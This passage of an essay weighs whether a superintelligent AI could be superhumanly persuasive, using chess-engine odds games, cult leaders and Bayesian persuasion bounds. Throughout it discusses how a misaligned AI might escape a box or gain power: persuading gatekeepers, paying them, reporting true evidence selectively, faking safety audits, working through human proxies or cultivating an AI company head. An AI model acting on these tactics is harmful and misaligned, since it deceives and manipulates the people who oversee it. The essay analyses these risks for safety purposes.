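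| 2. Ordinary human | Match the best salesman at the local car dealership | Few people spend even 1% of their time learning to persuade, while AI trains on everything | Human persuaders can offer money, status or company in return |
| 3. Charismatic leader | Give some people completely new goals | Many people already treat an AI as a trusted adviser | Such leaders may owe their success mostly to their circumstances |
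| 4a. Many leaders at once | Do the same to huge numbers of people, with a different appeal for each | It only has to repeat level 3 | It needs access to all those people, and tailoring may add little |
| 4b. Truly hypnotic | Make people do some things they would never normally do, by means that seem incomprehensible | People sometimes act out of character, and an AI might work out why | Hypnosis seems to need a willing subject |
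| 5. Arbitrary control | Make someone do anything their body can do | For any action, some state of the brain would produce it | A conversation may carry too little information in either direction |

The author would be surprised by anything above 4a, and very surprised by level 5.

The case against 4b includes a useful warning about extrapolation. Selling a car to someone who doesn't want one is close to impossible, not just slightly harder than selling one to someone who does. If hypnosis works only on people who want it to, getting better at hypnotising them may not help with the unwilling. On 4a, the author doubts that people differ enough for a message written for one person to do much better than one written for one of about a hundred types of people. That is a guess, but experimenters could test it.

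The author's evidence for level 5 is weaker than it may look. Researchers have triggered seizures in rats by making certain neurons sensitive to light and then shining light onto the exposed brain, which shows that a precise outside signal can push a brain into a particular state. The author accepts that this is very different from talking to someone, and that a seizure is much cruder than picking up a chosen object. The other evidence is that people who have an AI model's internal numbers can construct innocent-looking inputs that make it produce an output of their choice, but nobody has the equivalent numbers for a human being.

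Lack of information is a more serious obstacle here than lack of cleverness. The post gives the example of two computers that show the same picture, one running Windows and the other Linux. An attack that works on one will usually fail on the other, and an attacker who sees only the screen may not know which is which. Similarly, two people might answer all of a persuader's questions identically and still differ in whatever the final trick depends on. Chaos in the brain could make the problem worse.

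The levels help show what two people disagree about, but they leave out the channel. Cult leaders have persuaded followers to give away everything they own. Doing this through years of daily contact is a level 3 achievement. An AI that could get any stranger to do the same with ten words would be near level 5. Which level is possible therefore depends on how long the AI may talk and whether the listener can walk away.

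*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that a modest edge in persuasion would be enough. It points to users who already feel something like romantic love or religious awe toward today's chatbots. The author concedes that these users are probably more mentally ill than average, but an AI looking for human helpers can start with whoever is easiest to persuade.

### A chess engine with half its pieces

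*Levels of superpersuasion* argues that an AI can fail, however intelligent it is, if there are tight enough limits on what it can learn and do. In the paper's example, a far superhuman chess program that can use only half its pieces will lose to a mediocre human. Likewise, a far superhuman AI could do a lot more with legs and a gun than with 500 words, which would hardly be enough to talk a mediocre human into a terrible act.

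Caplan makes a similar economic argument elsewhere in his interview, while discussing whether AI could help people make biological weapons. Production usually needs many different inputs, and more of one can't make up for a shortage of another. If you have only half the materials for a car, hiring more workers won't help you finish it.

The general principle is sound, but the chess example is bad, or at least much less reliable than it sounds. Leela Chess Zero, a free chess program, has versions that volunteers trained to play "at odds", meaning that they start without some of their pieces. By December 2025 these versions had played more than a million games against people online.

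Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) gives enough figures for a rough estimate. It values a queen at 9 points, a rook at 4.6, a pair of bishops at 7 and a knight at 3, and says that each missing point costs Leela about 70 rating points. Without its queen, Leela performed like a player rated between 2000 and 2700, depending on how fast the game was. Now take away half its pieces, leaving the pawns alone:

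- Without both bishops and both knights, Leela has lost four of its eight pieces, worth 13 points. That is 4 points more than a queen, so its rating should be about 280 lower, or roughly 1700 to 2400.
- Without its queen and both bishops, it has lost 16 points, about half the total value. Its rating should be about 490 lower than at queen odds, or roughly 1500 to 2200.

An average player on Lichess, the site where Leela plays, is rated around 1500. By this estimate, Leela with half its pieces would be about even with such a player in slow games and would usually win fast ones.

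The estimate probably overstates Leela's strength. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a forum post that collects results for many handicaps, suggests that people who start winning move on to a harder setting, while people who keep losing stay interested. Leela also moves quickly, which tempts its opponents to hurry. One reader of the post, who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess, beat Leela without its bishops and knights on about the tenth attempt, in a game of about 40 minutes. So a near-beginner can beat a superhuman engine that has half its pieces, given plenty of time and the chance to fail nine times without consequence, but a guard who is trying to keep an AI in a box might not get that many chances.

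With smaller handicaps, Leela beats very good players. In November 2025, strong players in Jerusalem played slow games against it for prize money. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that Leela won 18 of the 31 games it started without a rook, drew 8 and lost 5, while playing up to a dozen people at once. Every player who beat it had an accuracy score of at least 97%, and some players with scores above 90% lost. In fast games, Leela also beat the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best players in the world. It won 14–2 without a knight and later 9½–4½ without a rook, according to Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*.

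Leela needed more than strength to do this. A normal engine judges each move by the opponent's best reply, so in a lost position every move looks equally hopeless. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who works on the project, explains in *Major upgrade to Leela Odds Bots* that deeper analysis used to give worse results because it turned up too many good moves for Leela's opponent. The upgrade let Leela search further ahead without this problem. *Search-contempt* (2025), a paper on the method, puts the gain at around 150 rating points. If persuasion is similar, an AI with a weak case would gain more from knowing which mistakes its listener is likely to make than from being clever in general.

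Extra thinking time helps the human a great deal. Against top-50 grandmasters in fast games, again without a rook, Leela performed almost 600 rating points better than it did in the slow games in Jerusalem. In March 2026 the Leela Chess Zero project offered $300 to the first strong player to come out ahead over 30 fast games in which Leela gave up its queen for one of the opponent's knights. *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that several grandmasters tried and failed before Jeffery Xiong won 20–14. The project thinks each extra minute of thinking time would have made Leela's results noticeably worse. A listener who can sleep on a request before answering has the same advantage as a human player in a slow game.

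These results show that intelligence can overcome a much bigger handicap than most people would guess. But they don't refute Caplan, because missing pieces are a different kind of handicap from a word limit. Leela starts from a losing position and can win only if its opponent makes mistakes. In the queen-for-knight games, a human needed more than 70 moves on average to beat it, and each move was a chance to make a mistake. A persuader with ten words and no reply is more like an engine that has all its pieces but may make only one move. No engine, however strong, can win that way, because the quickest checkmate takes two moves and needs the opponent to play two terrible ones.

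The 500-word limit is somewhere in between. If the AI has to send all 500 words at once, it gets one long move. If it can send 50 words at a time and read a reply after each, it gets ten moves, which is closer to a real game. The post doesn't specify which version applies, but an AI that can read replies would probably be much more dangerous.

### The cat and the carrier

In the talk on Idle Words, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski gives an example in which the channel barely works. Stephen Hawking wants his cat to get into its carrier. He can model the cat's behavior and may know a lot about cats, but if the cat doesn't want to go in, he can't make it. Even a career spent studying feline motivation instead of physics wouldn't have enabled him to talk the cat into it.

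Cegłowski anticipates the complaint that he chose Hawking because Hawking was disabled. He replies that an AI on a server would have no body and would also have to get what it wants by talking. He also offers a version with Einstein, who could try to grab the cat but would then be relying on muscle rather than intelligence. The argument remains popular, and Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) repeated it approvingly ten years after the talk.

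The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, replied in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* that, given enough time, you could train the cat to enter the carrier by rewarding it. You could also hire someone to put it there, and an AI with an internet connection could hire people too. Most importantly, unlike cats, humans constantly act on abstract ideas and chains of reasoning, so it is easier to persuade a person than a cat through text or speech alone.

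The first two replies are correct but change the subject. Rewarding the cat for weeks takes treats as well as a clever trainer, and hiring someone takes money and doesn't persuade the cat of anything. These replies show that a superintelligence might get its way without superpersuasion, which matters if you are worried about what it will do, but they don't show how persuasive it could be.

The point about language is much better, and it defeats the argument as Cegłowski states it, along with Timwi's similar comparison. An AI can describe nonexistent dangers to a human listener, make promises, appeal to principles and invent a daughter in a burning house. It doesn't need to think like a human to do this, just as an angler doesn't need to think like a trout to catch one. An AI that has learned from a vast amount of human writing also has far more information about people than an angler has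 about trout. This answers Cegłowski's other objection, that there is no guarantee a mind far smarter than ours could "think like a human", any more than we can think like a cat.

Language also gives people defenses that cats lack. A person can decide on Monday to refuse whatever anyone offers on Friday, ask a friend whether an offer sounds suspicious, or read about a new trick in a newspaper. MIRI's reply shows that words can influence people in ways they can't influence cats, but it gives no reason to think ten words would be enough to make someone give up what they care about most.

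## A leader more persuasive than any in history

Caplan gave his persuader ten words, whereas founders of religions and leaders of revolutions have years. The most successful of them have talked followers into giving up their money, their families and sometimes their lives. Could a superintelligence be more persuasive than they were?

A commenter on *AI 92 Behind the Curve*, a 2024 issue of Mowshowitz's newsletter, quotes an exchange in which the blogger nostalgebraist grants that an AI might become another L. Ron Hubbard, the science-fiction writer who founded Scientology. But nostalgebraist wasn't convinced that anyone could do better than the best cult leaders so far, for example by founding a "super-cult" that would attract people who normally want nothing to do with cults.

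Scott Alexander replied that anyone who thinks an ability stops at the most extreme level observed should have to show why. Socrates might have guessed that nothing gets colder than about 40°F, because Athens rarely gets colder than that. Physicists later found a real limit, absolute zero, at about −460°F, and justified it with theory and careful experiments. Alexander had seen nothing similar for manipulation, so by default he assumed the best known manipulator is not the limit.

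Alexander ranked Hitler, who joined a party of 55 members and ruled Germany about thirteen years later, above Hubbard. Alexander ranked Muhammad higher still, though he considered him a genius at creating movements rather than evil or manipulative. Muhammad was a merchant who began by converting his family and friends, and he led all of Arabia by the time he died. Alexander wrote that "the level above Mohammed is the one we should be worried about."

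### Athenian winters and a pot of water

Socrates knew from a single trip north that it could get colder than the usual low in Athens. According to Plato, he walked barefoot over ice during a winter campaign in northern Greece. The usual Athenian low reflected the local climate rather than a limit on how cold it could get.

But some records mark limits. Water in an open pot at sea level never gets much above 212°F, because a bigger fire only makes it boil away faster. Someone who had tried a dozen fires of different sizes could reasonably conclude that there was a limit, even without knowing why. That limit applies only to open pots, since water in a pressure cooker reaches about 250°F.

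The highest value in a sample can help us estimate the true maximum if we know how the sample came about. In the Second World War, Allied statisticians estimated German tank production from the serial numbers on captured tanks. For August 1942 they estimated 327 tanks, while conventional intelligence estimated 1,550. German records later showed 342. The method worked because factories numbered their parts in sequence, so the highest number in a decent sample was probably close to the last one made. Nobody knows anything comparable about how persuasive ability is distributed.

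A record can also be near the human limit but far from what a nonhuman could achieve. In 2012 a cheetah at the Cincinnati Zoo ran 100 meters in 5.95 seconds, against Usain Bolt's 9.58. No amount of data about human sprinters would have predicted this. But part of the limit on persuasion may lie in the listeners, and a superintelligence would have the same listeners as everyone else. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) mentions influential theories that there are hard psychological limits to how far people can be persuaded. It says these limits may restrict further gains by AI, although it expects AI to become more persuasive in the near future.

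Alexander is right that it would be a strange coincidence if the ceiling on persuasiveness were exactly as high as the best person so far. But nostalgebraist claimed only that it was "not at all clear" that anyone could do better, which doesn't need much proof. A ceiling slightly above the best human would be no coincidence if talented people had been pushing against it for thousands of years. In *The Three AI Pills*, Mowshowitz complains that people confuse the claim that an upper bound exists with the claim that we are near it. It is just as easy to assume that if there is some room above us, there must be a lot, and anyone who expects an AI to be far more persuasive than Muhammad also has a burden of proof.

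### Talent and circumstance

Alexander remarks that Hubbard may only show how successful a cult leader can get before people stop calling them one. If we move the most successful founders into other categories, such as "prophet" or "dictator", the cult leaders left in the sample will seem to have reached a limit on success.

However, Alexander's ladder ranks people by what they achieved, and much of that didn't come from persuasion. Muhammad led an army back to the city that had expelled him. Alexander cites an estimate that 90% of Germans approved of Hitler even during the war, but criticizing Hitler could get a German killed. Even *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, which agrees with Alexander about the danger, notes that converts are hard to win and that religions have grown mostly through high birth rates, military conquest and official adoption.

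A leader's success also depends heavily on circumstances. Hitler's party won 2.6% of the vote in May 1928 and 37.3% in July 1932, after the Depression had put millions of Germans out of work. He is unlikely to have become that much more persuasive in four years. Alexander anticipates this objection and answers that racism and discontent have existed everywhere forever, while there has been only one Hitler. But careers like his would also be rare if they required both unusual talent and an unusual opportunity.

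As a test of persuasive skill, sceptics suggest looking for people who have succeeded repeatedly in different places. A chess champion beats one new opponent after another, but famous politicians tend to rise once or twice, in one country. Napoleon may be the best counterexample. In March 1815 he landed in France from exile with about a thousand men and was back in power in less than three weeks, after soldiers sent to stop him joined him. But many of those soldiers had served under him before. The test is also a little unfair, since a successful dictator has no reason to move abroad and start again.

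A simple model shows how misleading the record-holders can be. Suppose success is the sum of skill and luck, which follow bell curves of equal width. Someone whose success is five standard deviations above the mean is one in 3.5 million, but their skill will, on average, be only about 3.5 standard deviations above the mean, a level that roughly one person in 5,000 reaches. Germany in Hitler's time had about 65 million people, so some 13,000 of them would have been at least that skilled.

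Sceptics who say that the great leaders were lucky can't easily use the same leaders to show the limits of persuasive skill, because many people with more skill presumably never got the chance to use it. But if much of the leaders' success came from luck, a superintelligence with much more skill would gain less from that skill than Alexander's ladder suggests.

### A different persuader for each listener

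A commenter on *The Three AI Pills* describes how an AI could be more persuasive than any human using only abilities that humans already have. Some salespeople, politicians and cult leaders seem able to make people agree with them just by talking. None of them can persuade everybody, but the commenter thinks "most people are susceptible to someone". An AI with all of their abilities could use the approach that suited each listener, and would therefore persuade most people.

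This argument is attractive because it needs no extrapolation. In each conversation, the AI does only what some human could have done with that listener, and it is superhuman only on average across conversations.

How much the AI gains depends on whether the human persuaders succeed with different people. Suppose there are ten of them, and each can move 10% of listeners:

- If they all move the same credulous tenth, the combined persuader also moves 10%.
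- If falling for one of them is independent of falling for another, it moves 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.
- If nobody falls for more than one of them, it moves everyone.

Some people are probably easier to persuade in general, which would put the true figure for this example somewhere between 10% and 65%.

The argument also requires that each person would accept the same request from at least one persuader. A man might buy a timeshare from one persuader and join a church because of another, even if nobody alive could persuade him to let a dangerous AI out of its box. If every human persuader would fail with him, a persuader with all their abilities would fail too, unless the combination could do something that none of them could do separately. So the argument is fairly convincing for requests that some human could get most people to accept, but much less convincing for the drastic requests that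 people worry about.

Another assumption is that the AI can copy a persuader's strengths without being that person. A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* brings up Daryl Davis, a Black musician who got members of the Ku Klux Klan to leave it by befriending them. It is hard to keep believing what the Klan teaches about Black people when one of them is your friend. An AI could learn every word Davis said and still lack what made those words persuasive. Mowshowitz answers objections of this sort by saying that an AI can acquire a human presence if it needs one, at worst by giving a person an earpiece and telling them what to say. That might be enough for a sales call, but the AI would first have to recruit a suitable person, and Davis's method also required long friendships.

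Finally, the AI has to keep its listeners apart so that they can't compare what it told them. A politician can privately promise farmers expensive wheat and city people cheap bread, but only until the two groups talk. Members of a movement talk to each other all the time, so the combined persuader is better suited to making a million private requests than to founding a religion, the case nostalgebraist and Alexander were arguing about.

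### Rehearsing on simulated people

Mowshowitz had gone to a conference where he met people who took advanced AI seriously but thought humans were already about as persuasive as anything could be. In *AI 92 Behind the Curve* he responds by building a better persuader out of parts. He starts with an imitation of the best human persuaders. He lets it read every small signal from the listener correctly, gives it limitless time to think and a store of knowledge, and takes away its stupid and emotional mistakes. Before speaking, it can also rehearse using Monte Carlo tree search, which game programs use to choose a move by trying out many possible continuations. Here the AI would try out the conversation on simulated humans. Mowshowitz concludes that it would be "a persuasion monster", though he admits he isn't sure how early in AI's development it would appear. (He also admits that he failed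 to persuade anyone at the conference.)

None of these additions seems likely to make a persuader worse. But the rehearsal is only useful if the simulated humans react as the real listener would. A Go program doesn't have this problem, because its simulated board follows exactly the same rules as the real one. When a simulation is inaccurate, a search will tend to pick remarks that work in rehearsal only because of the simulation's errors, and these will fail in the real conversation.

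A rough calculation shows how much accuracy matters. Suppose the AI thinks of *n* possible remarks and uses the one that did best in rehearsal. If the real effects and the rehearsal scores follow bell curves and have a correlation of *r*, then the chosen remark will on average beat a typical one by

r × z(n)

standard deviations, where z(n) is the expected value of the best of *n* random draws. For ten draws z(n) is about 1.5, and for a million it is about 4.9.

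An AI that rehearses a million remarks on a poor simulation of the listener (r = 0.3) gains about 1.5 standard deviations, barely more than the 1.4 or so it would gain by rehearsing only ten on an excellent simulation (r = 0.9).

A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* makes a similar argument that is more favorable to the AI. If you can simulate someone "with high fidelity", you can test arguments on the simulation and keep whatever works. Another commenter, who had insisted that persuasion involves far more than words, conceded having no real argument against this. But the argument depends entirely on being able to simulate someone that accurately.

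The best human persuaders often fail because the listener leaves, but Mowshowitz's construction assumes they fail because they think too slowly, know too little or make mistakes. An AI would also need the listener to stay, however well it had rehearsed. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* points out that AI is most persuasive when people engage for a long time with arguments full of information, and that this may be one of the hardest things to get them to do in ordinary life.

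### Evolution and practice

Another sceptical argument is that evolution has already brought humans close to the limit of persuasive ability. A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* thought that persuading others has long affected how many children people have, whereas proving theorems has not. We should therefore be much closer to the limit in persuasion than in mathematics, and AI should surpass us in mathematics long before it does in persuasion. The commenter was not very sure of this, because AI was already writing good oral arguments for Supreme Court cases and persuasive posts on a forum where people invite others to change their minds. Someone else replied that readers of that forum expect careful reasoning, which is a different skill from cult leaders' skill.

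The evolutionary argument leaves out that natural selection presumably also favored listeners who weren't easily talked out of their food. Cheetahs and gazelles have been making each other faster for millions of years, yet a good motorcycle can outrun both, so this kind of competition doesn't necessarily reach the limit of what is possible. Selection also had to work with a brain that runs on about 20 watts and gets only one lifetime of experience. A sceptic could answer that what matters is our resistance, since a superintelligence would have to overcome it. That resistance evolved against other humans, who were usually standing in front of us and had reputations to lose, so it might work better or worse against a machine.

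Lack of practice is a more immediate problem for AI. Language models learn about people mostly by reading what they write. This teaches a model to predict what people will say, but gives it little experience of trying to change their minds. A computer can check a program overnight, but finding out whether somebody has really changed their mind may take months. An AI could practice on other AIs, which may not react as people do, or a company could hire many people for it to practice on. Companies also have huge numbers of past conversations, including some in which users say the AI convinced them, though people also say this to be polite.

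*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) suggests that an AI could become extremely persuasive through training aimed at persuasion, or as a by-product of improving the abilities that persuasion draws on, so direct practice may not be necessary. This seems plausible for sales and fundraising, where the AI could then refine its technique on millions of people.

Getting good at founding religions would be much harder, because each attempt takes decades and there are few great successes to study. Existing trials don't come close to measuring persuasion like Muhammad's, which has drawn followers for fourteen centuries. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) warns that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the humans it tested, and that the effects of both human and AI persuasion shrank substantially within months.

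### Would another Lenin be enough?

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* tries to show that the most extreme levels of persuasive power are irrelevant. Its author had been arguing with a friend who believed that there is mostly "an efficient market for power". An efficient market has few bargains because other people have already bought them. Similarly, on the friend's view, there should be few easy ways to take over a country, because other ambitious people are looking for them too and everyone else pushes back. A computer can be hacked in a moment, but a society notices that something strange is going on and adapts.

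The author answers by pointing to dictators:

1. Some humans who started with little have gained enormous power over a country.
2. A superintelligence could win followers at least as well as they did.
3. So a superintelligence could gain that much power too, by working through human proxies.

This only requires an AI to be as persuasive as Lenin. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* describes a far more extreme case, in which an AI can reliably convince most people of any viewpoint in one conversation.

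The author has several replies to the objection that Lenin was lucky. Lenin spent years failing before a war gave him his opportunity, and an AI could wait as well. It could also destabilize a society that was doing fine, as Lenin advised his followers to do. It could support many proxies at once, then concentrate on those who were making progress. The author adds that calculated political ambition is rare in general but much more common among dictators, so luck can't be the whole explanation. That is true, but luck may still determine which ambitious people succeed.

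Supporting many proxies works best if they fail for unrelated reasons. In a quiet decade they may all fail together, because none of them has a war or a depression to exploit. Each additional proxy also makes exposure more likely. If each of 100 proxies has an independent 2% chance of exposure, the chance that at least one is exposed is 87%. People would then start looking for the others, which is the kind of reaction the author's friend had in mind.

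A greater difficulty is that Lenin only had to be persuasive enough to take power in Russia in 1917. The government he overthrew had been in office for about eight months and was losing control of its army. In the election that followed, his party won about a quarter of the vote, and two months later it closed the new assembly by force. He had persuaded a determined minority, but he needed armed men to take and keep power. A superintelligence might face opponents who have AI advisers of their own, so being as persuasive as Lenin might be of little use. One commenter even suggests that if AI makes everyone more persuasive, more people will compete for power and power will end up more evenly spread.

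The AI would also have to keep control of its proxy, who might stop taking its advice after becoming dictator. The author expects AI surveillance to help future dictators keep their subordinates in line. A dictator who relied on the AI for surveillance would find the AI hard to get rid of, but a reasonably paranoid one would see that danger.

The author's best suggestion is for the AI to persuade the head of an AI company before trying to persuade whole countries. Such people tend to expect AI to turn out well, and like everyone else they are biased in favor of things they helped to create. Their companies' models also write code that runs almost everywhere and talk to almost a billion people. Colleagues and outside evaluators might still notice that something was wrong. But ordinary flatterers have won the trust of kings, and the AI would be talking to one person, perhaps every day for years,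 who already wanted to believe it was trustworthy.

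## The perfectly rational listener

The head of an AI company who already wants to trust the AI is easy to persuade. Economists have studied a listener who is much harder to persuade, one who always draws exactly the right conclusion from what she hears. No such person exists, but defining her this precisely lets us calculate, without describing the persuader's mind, how often anyone could persuade her.

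### Sorting doesn't change the total

A listener of this kind follows Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after = odds before × (chance of seeing this evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of seeing it if the claim is false)

Suppose 10 of every 100 paintings a dealer sells are forgeries. A laboratory test flags 9 of those 10 forgeries and 18 of the 90 genuine paintings. Before the test, the odds that a painting is forged are 1 to 9. The test is 4.5 times as likely to flag a forgery as a genuine painting, so a flag raises the odds to 1 to 2, a probability of one-third. If the test doesn't flag the painting, the probability falls to 1 in 73.

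A buyer therefore has a prior of 10% and a posterior of 33% if the test flags the painting or about 1.4% if the painting passes. The test flags 27 paintings and passes 73, so the buyer's average posterior over all 100 is 10% again. The average has to match the prior because the test only sorts the paintings into two groups and doesn't change how many are forged. In general, a rational listener's expected posterior equals her prior, because if she expected the evidence to leave her more confident, she should already be more confident.

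This applies to persuaders as well as laboratories. A persuader who controls the evidence can choose how to sort the cases but can't change the total.

### The prosecutor and the judge

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, the economists Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) worked out how much a persuader can still achieve. In their main example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and minds both kinds of mistake equally, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. Both start with a prior probability of guilt of 0.3. The prosecutor decides what to investigate (which witnesses to call, which forensic tests to order) and must then report the full result honestly.

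With no investigation, the judge always acquits. If the investigation reveals the whole truth, she convicts 30% of the time. The prosecutor can do better with an investigation that always incriminates a guilty defendant and also incriminates three-sevenths of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge knows that half of these 60 people are guilty, which is just enough for her to convict. (Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she does what the prosecutor prefers when she is exactly torn.)

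So she convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. No other investigation would get more convictions, because each group she convicts must be at least half guilty. Only 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty, so she can convict at most 60.

The judge's decisions are no more accurate than if she hadn't listened. She decides 70 cases correctly, by convicting 30 guilty people and acquitting 40 innocent ones, and she would also have decided 70 correctly by acquitting everyone without listening.

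The prosecutor gains only because the judge makes a yes-or-no decision. Suppose she instead gave each defendant a sentence in proportion to the probability of guilt, up to ten years. The average sentence would be three years whatever the prosecutor investigated, because the judge's average estimate of that probability would still be 0.3.

### A ceiling for every persuader

The same reasoning gives a limit for any prior and any threshold. Suppose a listener will act once her probability for some claim reaches *t*, and let *q* be the chance that a persuader gets her there. When the persuader succeeds, her posterior is at least *t*, and when the persuader fails, it is at least zero. Her average posterior is therefore at least *q* × *t*. But her average posterior equals her prior, so

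q × t ≤ prior, and therefore q ≤ prior ÷ t

For the judge this gives 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 60%, which the prosecutor actually achieves.

Suppose a gatekeeper thinks the probability that a boxed AI is safe is 0.001. She will release it only if this rises to 0.9, which would be sensible if releasing a dangerous AI were nine times as bad as releasing a safe one is good. The AI's chance of persuading her is at most 0.001 ÷ 0.9, or about 1 in 900. If the AI is in fact dangerous, its chance is lower still. Among 9,000 such AIs, 9 would be safe. At least 90% of those she releases must be safe, so she would release at most 10 in all, including at most one of the 8,991 dangerous ones.

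More time doesn't help the AI. The listener's belief after each message is her prior for the next one, so the limit of 1 in 900 covers the whole conversation, however long. The AI also can't wear her down by trying repeatedly, because she treats every failed attempt as evidence against the claim.

Lying doesn't help either. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender gains at least as much in their model, where reports are honest, as in any other kind of communication between the same two people. A listener who knows how often the sender lies will discount what she hears.

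We have therefore put an upper bound on what a superintelligence could achieve, and we didn't have to imagine anything it might say. The argument relies only on facts about the listener, so the unimaginability objection doesn't apply to it.

The bound is much weaker when people act on small probabilities. A parent might run home if there were even a 1% chance that the house was on fire with a child inside. If the parent's prior is 0.001, the bound is 0.001 ÷ 0.01, or 10%. A persuader who can choose what to ask for would look for requests like this.

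### What the listener has to be like

The bound depends on several stipulations:

- The listener has a complete list of the possibilities, updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, and acts on the result.
- She knows the sender's strategy, meaning how the sender decides what to tell her in each possible case.
- She sees every logical consequence of what she knows.
- Nobody pays or threatens her.

Tadepalli (2022), in *Bayesian Persuasion?*, asked whether this model could help people learn from a persuasive AI. Eric Neyman replied that listing all the possible states of the world in advance would be practically impossible in most cases. Charlie Steiner replied that a real AI might get the judge to do something other than update by Bayes' rule. These are fair objections to using the model to describe people, but it is more useful as a list of what a persuader has to get around.

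Payment is the simplest way around the bound. Kamenica (2019) classes it as a change in incentives, not as persuasion. A large enough bribe lowers the gatekeeper's threshold for opening the box, so she will open it even if her probability that the AI is safe stays at 0.001. The bound still holds for the new threshold, but if that threshold is below 0.001, the bound doesn't limit how likely she is to open the box.

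Listeners also make mistakes when they act. *Rationality-Robust Information Design* (2022) adds random noise to how much the listener values each action, and *Computational Aspects of Bayesian Persuasion under Approximate Best Response* (2024) studies a listener whose choices are only approximately optimal. Such mistakes can hurt or help the persuader. The prosecutor's best investigation leaves the judge indifferent between convicting and acquitting, so a judge who then chooses at random would convict only about half of the 60 people it incriminates. The prosecutor might do better with a stronger case against fewer people. But a gatekeeper who occasionally opens the box against her own judgment gives the AI a chance of getting out that the bound doesn't include.

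### True evidence from a selective sender

A listener who doesn't know the sender's strategy is much worse off. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes a coin that lands heads either two-thirds of the time or one-third of the time, with both equally likely beforehand. Each head doubles the odds that the coin favors heads, and each tail halves them. Someone flips the coin ten times and tells you, truthfully, that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. How likely is it that the coin favors heads?

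The answer depends on how the speaker chose what to report:

- If the speaker had decided beforehand to report those three flips whatever happened, the odds are 8 to 1, or about 89%.
- If the speaker reports three heads whenever there are at least three, you have learned only that there were at least three, and the probability is about 59%.
- If the speaker reports every head, the other seven flips were tails, and the probability is about 6%.

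Now suppose a listener gives a probability of only 0.001 to the coin favoring heads. The sender tells her only about flips that landed heads, and she treats each one as if the sender had chosen that flip in advance. Each head doubles her odds, so 14 heads multiply them by about 16,000 and raise her probability above 0.9. A coin that favors tails will almost always produce at least 14 heads in 100 flips, so the sender succeeds without lying nearly every time, instead of 1 time in 900.

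A listener who knows that the sender reports only heads is much harder to fool, because she also learns from what the sender leaves out. According to Yudkowsky, when a one-sided advocate lists arguments for a conclusion, the listener's probability for that conclusion should rise with each new argument. It should then drop sharply when the advocate stops, because she now knows there are no more.

Yudkowsky points out that courts deal with selective evidence by hearing two opposed sides, so that someone has a motive to present each fact. He thinks this works nearly as well as one honest inquirer for questions with only two possible answers, but less well for questions with many sides.

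Even a human's strategy can be hard to work out. An essay in Phenomenal World imagines someone who flips a coin, looks at it, and says with a slight grin, "You might want to think about heads." The grin could be a hint, a trick, or a double trick for people who expect a trick.

This problem is worse with a superintelligence, because we should expect not to know its strategy. A rational listener could still assign probabilities to all the strategies she can think of, and her expected posterior would again equal her prior. But the limit of 1 in 900 would then be only her own estimate of how often she will be persuaded, and that estimate could be badly wrong.

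Suppose she thinks that a safe AI could certainly produce a convincing audit of its own design, and that a dangerous one could fake such an audit only 1 time in 10,000. She therefore expects to see an audit only about 1 time in 900. If she sees one, Bayes' rule raises her probability that the AI is safe from 0.001 to about 0.91, so she opens the box. But if dangerous AIs can fake the audit every time, they will persuade her every time, even though she applies Bayes' rule correctly, because she has underestimated what they can do.

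The sender may also have trouble choosing what to say. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (2024) considers a sender who picks which true facts to report in order to raise the listener's belief as far as possible. It proves that this problem is NP-complete, and most computer scientists believe such problems have no fast general solution. Sixty facts already allow more than 10^18 possible selections. This limits even a superintelligence, but it is probably not very comforting, because the result concerns the hardest cases and a persuader can succeed without finding the best selection. In the coin example, the sender only has to leave out the tails.

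### Arguments too hard to check

A listener who sees every logical consequence of what she knows can learn from new facts, but not from an argument that contains none, because she has already worked through it. Real listeners haven't worked through every argument, which is why they listen to them. A persuader can therefore exploit the gaps in their reasoning as well as the gaps in their knowledge of facts.

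Computer scientists have studied what observers with limited computing power fail to notice. As *Mathematical foundations of modern cryptography* explains, cryptographers treat two sources of data as identical if the observer can't tell them apart. *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014) applies a similar idea to games in which players have a reason to limit how much they compute. A player who puts little computation into predicting an opponent can be fooled by a pattern that a more thorough player would spot. For example, some simple kinds of circuit can't tell a random string with an even number of ones from a random string with an odd number, although anyone can do it by counting the ones. If honest and dishonest arguments differ only in ways that a listener lacks the computing power to check, she has to treat them alike.

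In *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, the researcher Abram Demski found a more surprising weakness. He considers a mathematician whose beliefs a computer could calculate, and who updates them by Bayes' rule whenever someone proves something to her. A "troll" tells her only true things but chooses their order.

Suppose she gives a probability of 50% to X, a statement that nobody has proved or refuted. No computable set of beliefs can recognize every theorem, so there is always some theorem T that she thinks is at most 50% likely if X is true. The troll proves to her that X implies T, which is correct because T is a theorem. She has to rule out the cases in which X is true and T is false, which make up at least half of the probability she gave to X. She keeps all the cases in which X is false, so her odds for X fall from 1:1 to at most 1:2. The troll can repeat this with another theorem.

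The troll could also reverse the trick, so that each proof doubles the odds. Then 14 well-chosen proofs would take her from 0.001 to above 0.9, just as 14 well-chosen heads did. The troll could bring her back down again, as often as it liked. It would need to know her beliefs in great detail to find the right theorems, but people who imagine superintelligent persuaders often stipulate such knowledge.

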